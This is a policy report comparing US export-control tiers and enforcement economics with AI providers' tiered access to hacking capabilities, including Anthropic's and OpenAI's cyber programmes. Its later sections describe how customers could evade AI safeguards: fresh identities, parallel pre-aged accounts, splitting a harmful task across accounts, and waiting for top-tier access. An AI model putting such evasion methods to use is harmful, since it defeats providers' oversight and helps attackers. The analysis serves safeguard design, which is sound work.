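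BIS had to widen the grounds for listing to make this policy work. The Entity List had been for organisations involved, or likely to become involved, in activities against US security or foreign policy interests. Under the October 2022 rule, a company can also pose a significant risk through circumstances "outside of its own control", such as a government's "sustained lack of cooperation" with checks. BIS reasons that it cannot tell whether such a company is following the rules, and that goods it cannot trace are more likely to reach a forbidden user. Axelrod said the aim was to prevent the diversion of American technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022).

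JD Supra's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* points out that the restrictions escalate whether the company or its government is at fault for a blocked check. Strict licensing makes sense in both cases, because a supplier that can't find out where its goods go has reason to stop sending them, however honest the buyer. But the Unverified List already warns suppliers and removes license exceptions. Moving the company to the Entity List groups it with firms that US agencies accuse of arming a foreign military, and it can then be removed only by a unanimous vote. BIS could have created a separate category for blocked checks, with equally strict licensing rules, that implied nothing about the company's conduct.

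### What happened after October 2022

In December 2022, nine Russian companies became the first to be added to the Entity List under the new policy. According to International Trade Insights' *BIS Adds 35 Chinese Entities to Entity List* (2022), they were listed because Russia did not help with timely checks and BIS could not confirm that the companies were legitimate.

The same month, BIS took about 25 Chinese organisations off the Unverified List after China let officials complete their checks. It removed another 27 in August 2023. BIS moved YMTC from the Unverified List to the Entity List in December 2022, but for reasons unrelated to a blocked check.

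China had more to lose than Russia. Chinese companies still bought large quantities of American technology, and their ministry could protect that trade by arranging visits. The United States had already cut Russia off from most sensitive goods after the invasion of Ukraine, so a further listing could block little additional trade.

The best figures on cooperation come from a second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which covers exports to China and Hong Kong.

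| US fiscal year (October to September) | Post-shipment checks selected | Total exports |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1,565,597 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2,067,020 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2,023,405 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1,907,162 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1,786,369 |

Fiscal year 2023 began six days before the new policy, and it had nearly four times as many checks as 2022. The increase fits the idea that the threat of escalation made China cooperate. But China also dropped its pandemic travel restrictions in the winter of 2022–23, which would have made visits easier under any policy. BIS also had more money. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that about $58 million of the bureau's funding growth since 2013 came in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, though BIS spent this money mainly on controls against Russia and a new office for technology supply chains.

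The removals show that China allowed checks it had delayed. The policy probably helped, but the yearly counts cannot separate its effect from that of the reopening. A proper test would compare how long China took to agree to each visit before and after October 2022, and would treat Hong Kong separately.

A strict timetable also requires someone to track the deadlines. When auditors looked, 99 of the 642 checks in the table were still open in BIS's case system, months or years after they should have closed. Officers had never carried out 23 of these checks, which covered goods worth $1.75 million. Most of the other 76 checks had taken place, but specialists had not submitted the results for closure. As a result, BIS had not added the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory checks to its watch list, and had not opened an investigative lead in five cases.

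BIS managers learned about the backlog from the auditors. The case system cannot alert supervisors to an overdue check, so they had to open the records one by one to find one. BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations, which call for routine monitoring and reports to the head of enforcement, and plans to replace the software.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still license sales to companies on the Entity List, so a company's actual access may also fall sharply while its entry on the list stays the same. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 criticizes the Biden administration for granting more than 2,100 such licences, mostly for the Chinese technology companies SMIC and Huawei. From April to December 2025, the bureau granted 16.

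### What the yearly totals can show

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to the same annual report. Only 54 were pre-licence checks, and the other 1,786 took place after shipment. The report credits export controls with keeping sensitive goods from "parties of concern", but it doesn't give the number of checks that went badly.

The Russia audit reports ratings for an earlier group of 676 checks, which officers made in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. These checks mainly concerned Russia or Belarus and were often made in countries that goods might pass through on the way there. BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. So 5.6% of the checks found signs of a violation, and another 13.9% were inconclusive.

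The State Department licenses exports of weapons and other military goods, and runs its own end-use checks under a programme called Blue Lantern. It closed more than 350 cases in fiscal year 2025 and judged 27% of them unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The share had been more than a third the year before.

The two agencies sort their results differently, so Blue Lantern's 27% can't be compared directly with the 5.6% in the Russia audit. The most common reason for an unfavourable Blue Lantern result was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. The State Department had adverse information about a foreign party, or considered it unreliable, in 29 cases, and could not confirm an order or delivery in 20. BIS would rate many of those refusals as unverified, so its two unsatisfactory ratings combined, at 19.5%, are a fairer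 comparison.

None of these percentages measures how often American goods are diverted. Officials choose buyers and shipments that already look risky, so the results should be worse than those for exports as a whole. The State Department, for example, keeps a watch list of about 295,000 entities to flag applications for possible checks. Checks can also miss diversion, because a skilled smuggler may never attract attention or may pass a check that covers only the goods on display.

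Year-to-year changes are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The share of checks with unfavourable results in South and Central Asia rose from 16.7% to 50% in fiscal year 2025, but the region accounted for only 4% of new Blue Lantern checks (about 16), so a few bad cases could explain the whole increase.

BIS also lacked a consistent way to choose targets. One specialist the auditors interviewed searched transactions from the previous 12 months, while another went back five years. Most did not know about or use the bureau's targeting guide. A rise in bad results could therefore mean that buyers had become less honest or that a specialist had become better at finding dishonest ones. To estimate the overall rate of diversion, BIS would also need to check some shipments at random.

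### Validated End-User status

A company can move up to Validated End-User status, which BIS created in 2007 for companies in China and soon extended to India. An approved company can receive specified goods at specified sites without its suppliers applying for a licence each time. To qualify, it must describe the goods and their intended use, show a record of civilian work and compliance with US export rules, and agree to visits by US officials. The committee that runs the Entity List also decides these applications.

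In October 2024 BIS opened the status to data centres that wanted advanced AI chips, though not to those in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Applicants had to disclose their owners and their current and expected customers, and explain how they protected their buildings and computers. These questions go beyond an ordinary end-use check because a data centre can keep every chip on site and still rent the computing power to a forbidden user.

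BIS dealt with that problem more directly in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered there. The threshold is 12 million points on the government's scale of chip performance, equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and linked data centres count together. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

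The rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for worldwide licensing tiers for advanced chips. BIS had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan.

In a rule published on 2 September 2025, BIS revoked the Validated End-User status of chip plants in China owned by the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Taiwan's TSMC also lost the status for its plant in Nanjing. The revocations took effect at the end of the year. BIS called the status a "loophole" that had let chip-making equipment reach these plants without licences. The plants now need licences, which let BIS control how much they produce and how advanced their technology is.

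The companies lost their status because American policy towards chip production in China had changed. They had passed the reviews and opened their sites to inspection, and BIS did not accuse them of diverting anything. A government may have good reasons to change its policy, particularly when a technology becomes more sensitive. But if it uses the same procedure for a policy change as for a breach of trust, the next applicant will reasonably doubt whether good conduct is enough to keep the status.

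### The 50% rule for affiliates

The Entity List's restrictions have traditionally applied only to the organisations it names. A listed company could therefore buy through a legally separate, unlisted subsidiary. When BIS caught that subsidiary, the company could set up another, much as a banned AI user can open a new account.

BIS tried to close this gap with its Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025. The rule automatically applies Entity List restrictions to any company in which listed entities, alone or together, directly or indirectly own at least 50% (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). If one listed company owns 30% of a buyer and another owns 25%, the total is 55% and the restrictions apply.

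Restrictions pass through indirect ownership one step at a time. Suppose a listed company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns half of a laser maker. The holding company becomes restricted because of its owner, and the laser maker becomes restricted because of the holding company. The laser maker is restricted even though the listed company's share of its profits would be only 30%, because the rule depends on control at each step.

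The rule shifts much of the work to suppliers. A supplier that knows its customer has a listed owner but cannot determine the size of the stake must get a licence before shipping, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. BIS based the rule on a similar US Treasury rule for financial sanctions, so many banks and large exporters already had ways to trace ownership.

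The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before the United States suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the continuing truce. So in December 2026, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company was not restricted merely because of its owner.

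Even if it were in force, the rule would miss an intermediary with no listed owner. A March 2026 indictment accuses three people of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers from the American company Super Micro to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The rule would stop such a route only if listed companies owned at least half of one of the intermediaries. Finding intermediaries that the rule doesn't cover takes investigators, or an officer who visits the address and asks where the servers are.

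### Few officers and announced visits

BIS had only 25 export control officers abroad when it asked Congress for money to raise the number above 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. Officers carried out about 88% of the checks in fiscal year 2025. If there were 25 of them that year, each made about 65 checks, as well as travelling, writing reports and negotiating access. In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected about one in every 10,300 exports to China and Hong Kong for a post-shipment check. Most of those exports were not especially sensitive, so the share for risky goods must be higher, but a buyer can still expect to go years without a visit.

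GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review of firearms exports, found that in regions with no dedicated officer, BIS sometimes relied for checks on Commerce Department staff whose main job is to promote American sales. The same employee might introduce an American gun maker to a foreign distributor, then have to inspect that distributor and put the sales at risk. The Commerce Department agreed to address the staffing gaps and the conflict of interest.

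BIS largely accepts the criticism about staffing numbers. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) reports that the agency requested 18 more export control officers and almost 200 more enforcement agents for fiscal year 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Export Controls Enforcement Act* (2025) also proposes an increase. More officers would mean more visits, but they would not have closed the 76 cases in which specialists left the results unprocessed in the computer system.

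Even with more staff, BIS could not inspect foreign factories unannounced, because its officers need the consent of the owner and often of the host government. IAEA inspectors can come at short notice under an Additional Protocol only because the state has agreed to it in advance.

How much an announced visit proves depends on the goods. If a company has sold a large furnace to a missile factory, it will struggle to get it back in time, and the furnace's absence will be obvious. But if it uses the furnace to make missile parts on its own premises, it can make something else that day. With AI chips, an officer can check serial numbers against the shipping records, but can't tell who has used the chips by looking at them.

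## What makes a party cooperate instead of cheating or starting again?

An importer that can expect to go years without a visit from a US official has little to fear from the next one, and many regulated firms are in a similar position. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) reports that environmental officials in Connecticut recorded about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties for only 21. The penalties averaged $221, which works out to less than $6 per known violation. In the standard theory, a firm complies if this costs less than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Official figures showed that most firms complied, although the theory implies that hardly any would do so to avoid an expected fine of $6.

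Official figures may overstate how many firms comply. Heyes points out that "compliant" usually means only that an agency has not shown otherwise, and cites a 1979 GAO estimate that just 3% of the sites officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. But some firms do obey rules that would be cheaper to break, and in 1988 the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation that applies directly to trust tiers.

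### Harrington's two groups

In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into a lightly inspected group and a watched group, which faces more inspections and larger fines. If the regulator catches a lightly inspected firm cheating, it moves the firm to the watched group. If it finds a watched firm complying, it may move the firm back.

*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model. In its light group, a firm has a 20% chance of inspection each round and a fine of 50 for cheating, so it expects to lose 10 by cheating. In the watched group, the chance is 50% and the fine is 300, for an expected loss of 150. Suppose complying costs 200 a round. With fines alone, the firm would always cheat, even if the regulator put every firm in the watched group, because complying would cost more than the expected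 fine.

Movement between the groups changes this. If each future round counts for 90% of the one before, a firm that always cheats is 500 worse off in the watched group than in the light one. By complying, a watched firm avoids the expected fine of 150. If inspectors return 90% of the watched firms they find complying to the light group, it also has a 45% chance of being back there by the next round, which is worth 0.9 × 0.45 × 500, or about 202. Complying is therefore worth about 352 to the firm and costs it only 200. Economists call the extra incentive "leverage".

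Once the firm is back in the light group, it cheats again. Over time, it cheats in the light group for about 69% of rounds and complies in the watched group for the other 31%, whereas fines alone would never have made it comply.

This is a gain if the aim is cleaner air, but it would be a poor result for an AI provider, because customers would behave while on probation and misuse the model after promotion. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that using two groups has no advantage if the regulator wants full compliance. A firm that always complies has no reason to fear the watched group, so the expected fine in the light group must by itself exceed the cost of complying. For partial compliance, Friesen finds a cheaper design in which the regulator moves firms into the watched group at random and never inspects the others.

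Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students play the part of firms for money. The table shows how often the watched group cheated, with the model's prediction in brackets.

| Cost of complying | 10% chance of return after a clean inspection | 90% chance of return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% (0%) | 18% (0%) |
| 200 | 49% (100%) | 37% (0%) |
| 375 | 81% (100%) | 64% (100%) |

A higher chance of return reduced cheating at every cost of complying, including the highest, where the model predicts no effect. But the students responded gradually, and were more likely to make the wrong choice when they lost little by it. A provider that sets its penalties just above the break-even point should therefore expect frequent cheating. In the light group, when complying cost 200 and the chance of return was 90%, the students cheated 89% of the time.

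Economists disagree about how far Harrington's model explains real regulators. Raymond (1999) objects in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* that the results depend heavily on all firms being identical and the regulator knowing their compliance costs. An AI provider doesn't know what access or misuse would be worth to a customer. In *Regulatory dealing*, Heyes and Rickman (1999) offer another explanation for high compliance, in which an agency tolerates violations in one area in exchange for compliance in another. If complying costs 15 in each of two areas and the largest fine in each is 10, a firm will pay both fines, 20 in total. But it will comply in one area for 15 if the agency then waives the fine in the other.

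The case for punishing repeat offenders more harshly is also weaker than it seems. Shimshack and Ward (2019) argue that when a regulator has limited resources, punishing a frequent violator's next offence more heavily than an occasional violator's may not reduce violations. Greenberg (1984) proposed adding a third group that firms can never leave, which sharply reduces cheating as long as inspectors make no mistakes. But Cason and Gangadharan note that if inspectors sometimes punish honest firms, every firm eventually ends up in the third group. For example, if a provider permanently banned customers after one failed check, and 1% of honest customers failed by mistake each month, it would lose 45% of its honest customers within five years.

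### The enforcement pyramid

The firms in Harrington's model care only about money. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) starts from evidence that real managers have mixed motives. In interviews and site visits at drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes, Braithwaite found managers who did expensive things because the law required them, even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Others took advantage of any inspector who trusted them. A regulator that begins with punishment insults the first kind of manager and may lose their goodwill, but the second kind will exploit a regulator that only persuades.

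Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator should begin with persuasion and become tougher only if the firm does not cooperate. They build on work by the political scientist John Scholz, who applied tit-for-tat to regulation. Under this strategy, a regulator cooperates first, retaliates if the firm cheats, and forgives it if it stops. Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid adds more steps. The regulator starts with advice at the wide base, where most cases are settled, and can move up through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking a licence. The threat of the top steps is supposed to persuade firms to cooperate at the bottom ones. BIS's Unverified List is like a middle step in this pyramid.

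Suppose an AI provider sees that a hospital's security tester has requested an exploit for a server outside the hospital's network. Under a pyramid of escalating responses, the provider first asks why. A tester who mistyped an address can explain and keep working. If the tester doesn't answer, the provider can warn the hospital, then temporarily restore the model's usual refusals, then move the account to a lower tier, and eventually close it.

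*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) collects the main objections to step-by-step escalation. It may be unsuitable for catastrophic risks, because the first violation could do the damage. Escalation also needs repeated dealings between the two sides, and a firm can get mixed messages if several regulators deal with it. The top penalty may be so severe that nobody believes the regulator would use it, as with revoking a major utility's licence. An AI provider could have the same problem if it threatened to cut off its largest customer.

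Another objection is that it is unfair for the regulator to respond to how cooperative a firm is, because a polite firm that causes widespread harm may get off more lightly than a stubborn one that breaks a minor rule. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, adds that regulators have found it difficult to escalate gradually in practice.

Braithwaite has since changed the theory to meet some of these points. As Baldwin and Black describe it, regulators still begin by negotiating, but they then deter firms that calculate whether to comply, and take away the licences of firms that are incompetent or irrational. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* also describes a pyramid of supports to complement the pyramid of sanctions.

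The pyramid is a sensible way for an AI provider to handle ambiguous evidence when little is at stake. With a tool that could shut down a power grid, the provider should reverse the order by suspending access first, asking questions immediately afterwards, and restoring access quickly if the answers are good. Suspending first will sometimes interrupt honest work, so it suits only the tiers where one misuse could be very serious.

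### What losing a tier costs

A simple calculation shows how much the threat of demotion can deter misuse. Suppose a customer values high-tier access at 10 a month more than the access it would have after demotion. The provider detects a misuse with probability 0.3, and a demoted customer needs 12 months to regain the tier. The monthly discount factor is 0.99, so a benefit next month counts for 99% as much as the same benefit now.

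Twelve months without the tier cost the customer:

10 × (1 − 0.99¹²) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 114

With a 0.3 chance of detection, the expected loss from cheating is about 34, so a customer who could gain 50 from one misuse has a reason to cheat, but one who could gain only 20 does not.

Now suppose the customer can start again under a new identity. This costs 5, and a new account spends one month on probation before it reaches the high tier. A customer whose old account is closed therefore loses 15, made up of the 5 for a new identity and a month of high-tier access worth 10. With 30% detection, the expected loss from misuse is now 0.3 × 15, or 4.5. Better detection won't solve this, because even catching every misuse would raise the expected loss only to 15, less than half of what it was with 30% detection when customers had to keep their identities.

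In general, the threat of demotion deters a misuse worth *g* if:

*g* < *p* × the smaller of *v*(1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ) and *k* + *v*(1 − δᵐ)/(1 − δ)

Here *p* is the chance of detection, *v* the monthly value of the tier, δ the discount factor and *T* the number of months it takes to regain the tier. A new identity costs *k* and starts with *m* months of probation.

The inequality assumes that the provider detects misuse at once or never, and that the customer knows the odds and cares only about the average result. It also assumes that demotion is the only penalty. A fine, a prosecution or a damaged reputation would raise the expected loss, but a rival provider selling similar access would lower it, since *v* would shrink to the difference between the two services. The formula also leaves out honest customers whom the provider demotes by mistake. They suffer the same loss of 114, so a provider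 can't keep increasing the penalty without driving some of them away.

### Why newcomers have to pay dues

The provider in this example could restore the original loss of 34 by extending probation, which keeps new accounts out of the high tier, to about eleven and a half months. But honest newcomers would then have to wait as long as cheats who came back under new names.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that this problem is hard to avoid when names are free. In its model, players from a large population meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. If both cheat, they get nothing. Everyone can see what each name has done, and new players replace some of the existing ones each round.

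If players must keep their names, they can all cooperate, because others will punish anyone who cheats. If they can change names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer, so veterans have to treat newcomers badly enough that nobody gains by starting again. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues". When 10% of players leave each round, veterans need to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time, and the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes or act out of malice.

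The dues can take milder forms. On eBay, for example, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer immediately. On a trust ladder, the dues are the months a new customer spends under full safeguards while a longstanding customer gets fewer refusals for the same work.

A provider could charge an entry fee instead, but a fee high enough to stop a rich cheat from buying new accounts would exclude honest users with little money, such as a volunteer who maintains open-source software. Friedman and Resnick show that even the best fee may exclude some poor users and still fail to deter the richest cheats.

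"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" recommends an identifier that each person can get only once for a given community. A trusted intermediary checks the person's real identity and uses cryptography to sign a pseudonym without seeing it. The community can then permanently ban the pseudonym without learning whose it is. This would suit individual users who worry about a provider linking their names to their questions. It is harder to apply to companies, because anyone who can cheaply register a new company can get another identifier. The intermediary would have to trace owners, as BIS tried to do with its 50% rule.

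### One actor with many accounts

Friedman and Resnick's players use one name at a time, but John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examines what happens when one actor runs many identities at once.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch for identities on a computer network, one actor can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. If every identity has to solve a puzzle that uses computing power, an attacker with 100 times as much power as the weakest honest user can still pass as 100 users, and as even more if the identities don't all have to solve their puzzles at the same time. Letting established identities vouch for new ones doesn't help either, because enough false identities can vouch for each other.

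An AI provider can act as that authority, but only if its identity checks are good enough to tell customers apart. An email address and a payment card are weak evidence of identity, and providers already face networks of fraudulent accounts.

Running accounts in parallel also makes probation much less effective. Suppose the customer in the earlier example opens several accounts in advance, at 5 each, and lets them complete probation together. When the provider closes one, the next is ready, so the customer loses only the 5 it paid for the closed account. The expected loss from a misuse falls from 4.5 to 1.5, provided the spare accounts cost nothing to keep. Even a year's probation would not change that figure, because all the spares can wait through the same year. A provider can reduce this advantage by requiring real work during probation, so that idle accounts earn no trust.

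An attacker can also split a harmful task across several accounts. An inspector who reads each account's log separately may see nothing wrong, even if the combined logs would reveal the task.

### The party that waits

The threat of demotion only deters a party that wants to keep its access. An employee who is about to resign, a company close to bankruptcy or a spy with a single target may not care what happens next month. If the customer in the example plans to leave after one more month, it can lose at most 10, and its expected loss falls from 34 to 3. Friedman and Resnick acknowledge the same weakness in their model, where players don't know in advance when they will leave. Players who did know would have a reason to cheat just before leaving.

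A patient cheat can behave well until it reaches the top tier and then misuse it once. At a monthly discount factor of 0.99, a theft worth 1,000 today is worth 886 if delayed a year. The cheat may also get useful work done on the lower tiers, so it might lose very little by waiting.

Requiring good conduct on the lower tiers filters out impatient cheats. If misuse has a 30% chance of being detected each month, someone who misuses the model every month has only a 1.4% chance of going undetected for a year. But a patient cheat does nothing wrong during that year, so a clean record cannot distinguish it from an honest customer. Iraq's clean inspection record was similarly misleading.

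Harrington's reward for good behaviour is lighter inspection, which is the wrong reward for tiered access to AI models. It suits a regulator that wants to save money on inspecting firms that can do limited damage. With AI models, it would give a patient cheat both greater access and less scrutiny. A provider should instead inspect customers more closely as they gain access to more dangerous abilities, and reward good conduct with quicker approvals or better tools.

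### The party that no penalty deters

Some parties would misuse the model even if they were certain to lose access forever. In the example, a customer who is permanently banned loses 10 / (1 − 0.99), or 1,000. With a 30% chance of detection, the expected loss is 300. A criminal who could steal a million from one hospital, or a government that wanted to disable an enemy's power grid, would consider either loss minor. A longer ladder or longer probation cannot deter them, because the ban already takes away everything the provider has to offer.

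Fines could add to the loss, but only up to what the offender owns and a court can reach. Heyes calls firms whose fines would exceed that limit "judgement proof", and describes research showing that some large American companies put their most environmentally risky work into subsidiaries with few assets. A company could hold its AI account through a similar subsidiary. Prosecution is also limited if the offender lives in a country that won't extradite them.

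A provider can try to keep out parties that no penalty would deter by checking applicants before it grants access, but it will still make mistakes. If a tier has 1,000 members and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being such a party, there is a 63% chance that the tier contains at least one. The provider therefore needs to cap the harm a single member could do before anyone stopped it, at a level the provider could accept if one member turned out to be malicious.

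A provider setting the cap has to consider both what the model will do and how much a member can request before an inspector notices. It also has to count linked accounts together, or a party with 20 accounts will have 20 times the limit. Restricting a hospital's tester to exploits for the hospital's own servers limits the harm less than it appears to, because an exploit for common software will also work on other organisations' servers with the same flaw. The provider should therefore base the cap on all the machines the exploit could break into, including those the tester has no permission to touch.

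## How do AI companies grade access to hacking capabilities?

Anthropic at first tried to keep malicious parties out by admitting very few members. If each member had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious, as in the last example, a tier of 50 would have about a 5% chance of including a malicious one, and a tier of 200 about an 18% chance. OpenAI started with identity checks that many people could take, but loosened its filters less for those who passed. The two designs have since become similar. Each company now has a wide tier for defensive work, a narrower one for organisations that test security by breaking into systems, and a top tier that it approves case by case.

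### Anthropic's closed list

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it judged better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They used the model to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source software, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to cover the cost.

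In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

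Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on the new members' code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This standard favours the organisations with the most to protect, and a single hospital would have struggled to meet it even if its security staff were highly trustworthy.

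Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the strongest tools, so a list of about 200 was only a start. The company found two ways to reach more people without giving them an unfiltered Mythos model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that in June it announced Fable 5, a version of the Mythos class for wider release. Fable 5's filters block dual-use security work.

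The second way, which began in August, was to put Mythos 5 inside tools that return only a finished result. Anthropic argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A customer of its Claude Security product submits a codebase and gets back a list of flaws, severity ratings and suggested patches, but can't ask for an exploit. This lowers the risk, but a list of flaws in widely used software would still help an attacker, so Anthropic offers the scans for code that the customer owns.

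### Anthropic's three tiers since October

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a single-level Cyber Verification Program for its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's September approval email to one company, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), lists what that level unblocked: basic penetration testing, red teaming (playing the attacker to test an organisation's defences) and bug bounty work (finding flaws for a reward).

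According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company replaced the single level with three tiers on 6 October and began moving Glasswing's members into the highest one. All three tiers include the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but the safeguards allow different amounts of security work in each. In April, only about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model. Six months later, individual researchers could apply to use a newer one, though the only security work unblocked for them was defensive.

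The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, writing rules that detect attacks and confirming that a reported flaw is real. To apply, individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and business registration number. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

Red Team Access adds penetration testing, imitating known attackers, and developing exploits and other attack tools. Only organisations can apply, and up to 75 of their people can use it. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks, and is limited to 25 people. Anthropic reviews each Specialized Access application with the US government, and the applicant must explain which of its tasks Red Team Access would still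 block.

Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to need only Defense Access. Running a power grid, for example, doesn't qualify a company for Specialized Access. Since 8 October, Anthropic has also offered some operators a separate Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which it describes as combining frontier models, on-site engineers and threat research (Anthropic, 2026).

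Every administrator in Anthropic's developer console counts toward the user limit, so a firm with 70 testers and six other people as administrators would exceed the limit of 75. All of the firm's workspaces would then lose this access until it removed someone. In the two upper tiers, a firm can add only people from the team it named in its application.

Members must also protect their own accounts. An organisation with Defense Access must confirm that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys, the secret codes that let software use an account, at least every seven days. From 15 December it will also need logins that a fake website can't capture, and it will have to stop using long-lived keys. Red Team Access already requires such logins, along with company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections and background checks. Specialized Access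 adds a single company-wide login system and malware protection on managed devices.

These duties mostly guard against outsiders who steal a member's login. Only the background checks concern the members' own intentions. Organisations themselves attest that they meet all of these duties.

Some activities stay forbidden in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic also requires data retention from all members unless it exempts them.

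### OpenAI's route to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI admitted that restrictions meant to prevent harm had "created friction for good-faith work". Individuals could now prove their identity to meet fewer blocks. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, Willison (2026) describes the check as a photo of a government ID processed by the company Persona. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group.

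In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added higher tiers and a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse security work less often and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) criticises hand-picked lists, argues for "clear, objective criteria" and says that no one should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

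OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what each level changed at the time. In one example, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a check for affected versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and tests it on a practice server. When the user then asks to run it against a live website, GPT-5.5 refuses, even for a verified user, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for attacking live targets and shows that it works by breaking into a test server. The hospital's security tester would therefore have needed the top level.

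In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removed the outer filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, while Red added models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the two tiers on requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or gaining administrator privileges.

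| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point. OpenAI's figures suggest that when a filter is removed, the model itself often still refuses the most dangerous requests, and OpenAI had to train a different model to get past those refusals. Saebo and colleagues had found that nearly all refusals from hosted models came from such filters, which made it look easy to open a model to one trusted account. OpenAI's figures cover only advanced techniques, so they don't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence.

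GPT-5.6-Cyber refused far fewer requests than GPT-5.6 Sol but was not always more capable. It scored lower on OpenAI's test of finding and reporting flaws, and OpenAI believes this was partly because it sometimes wrote shorter reports. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is a bigger advance. It wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same set-up, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability as Critical, the highest level in its risk framework.

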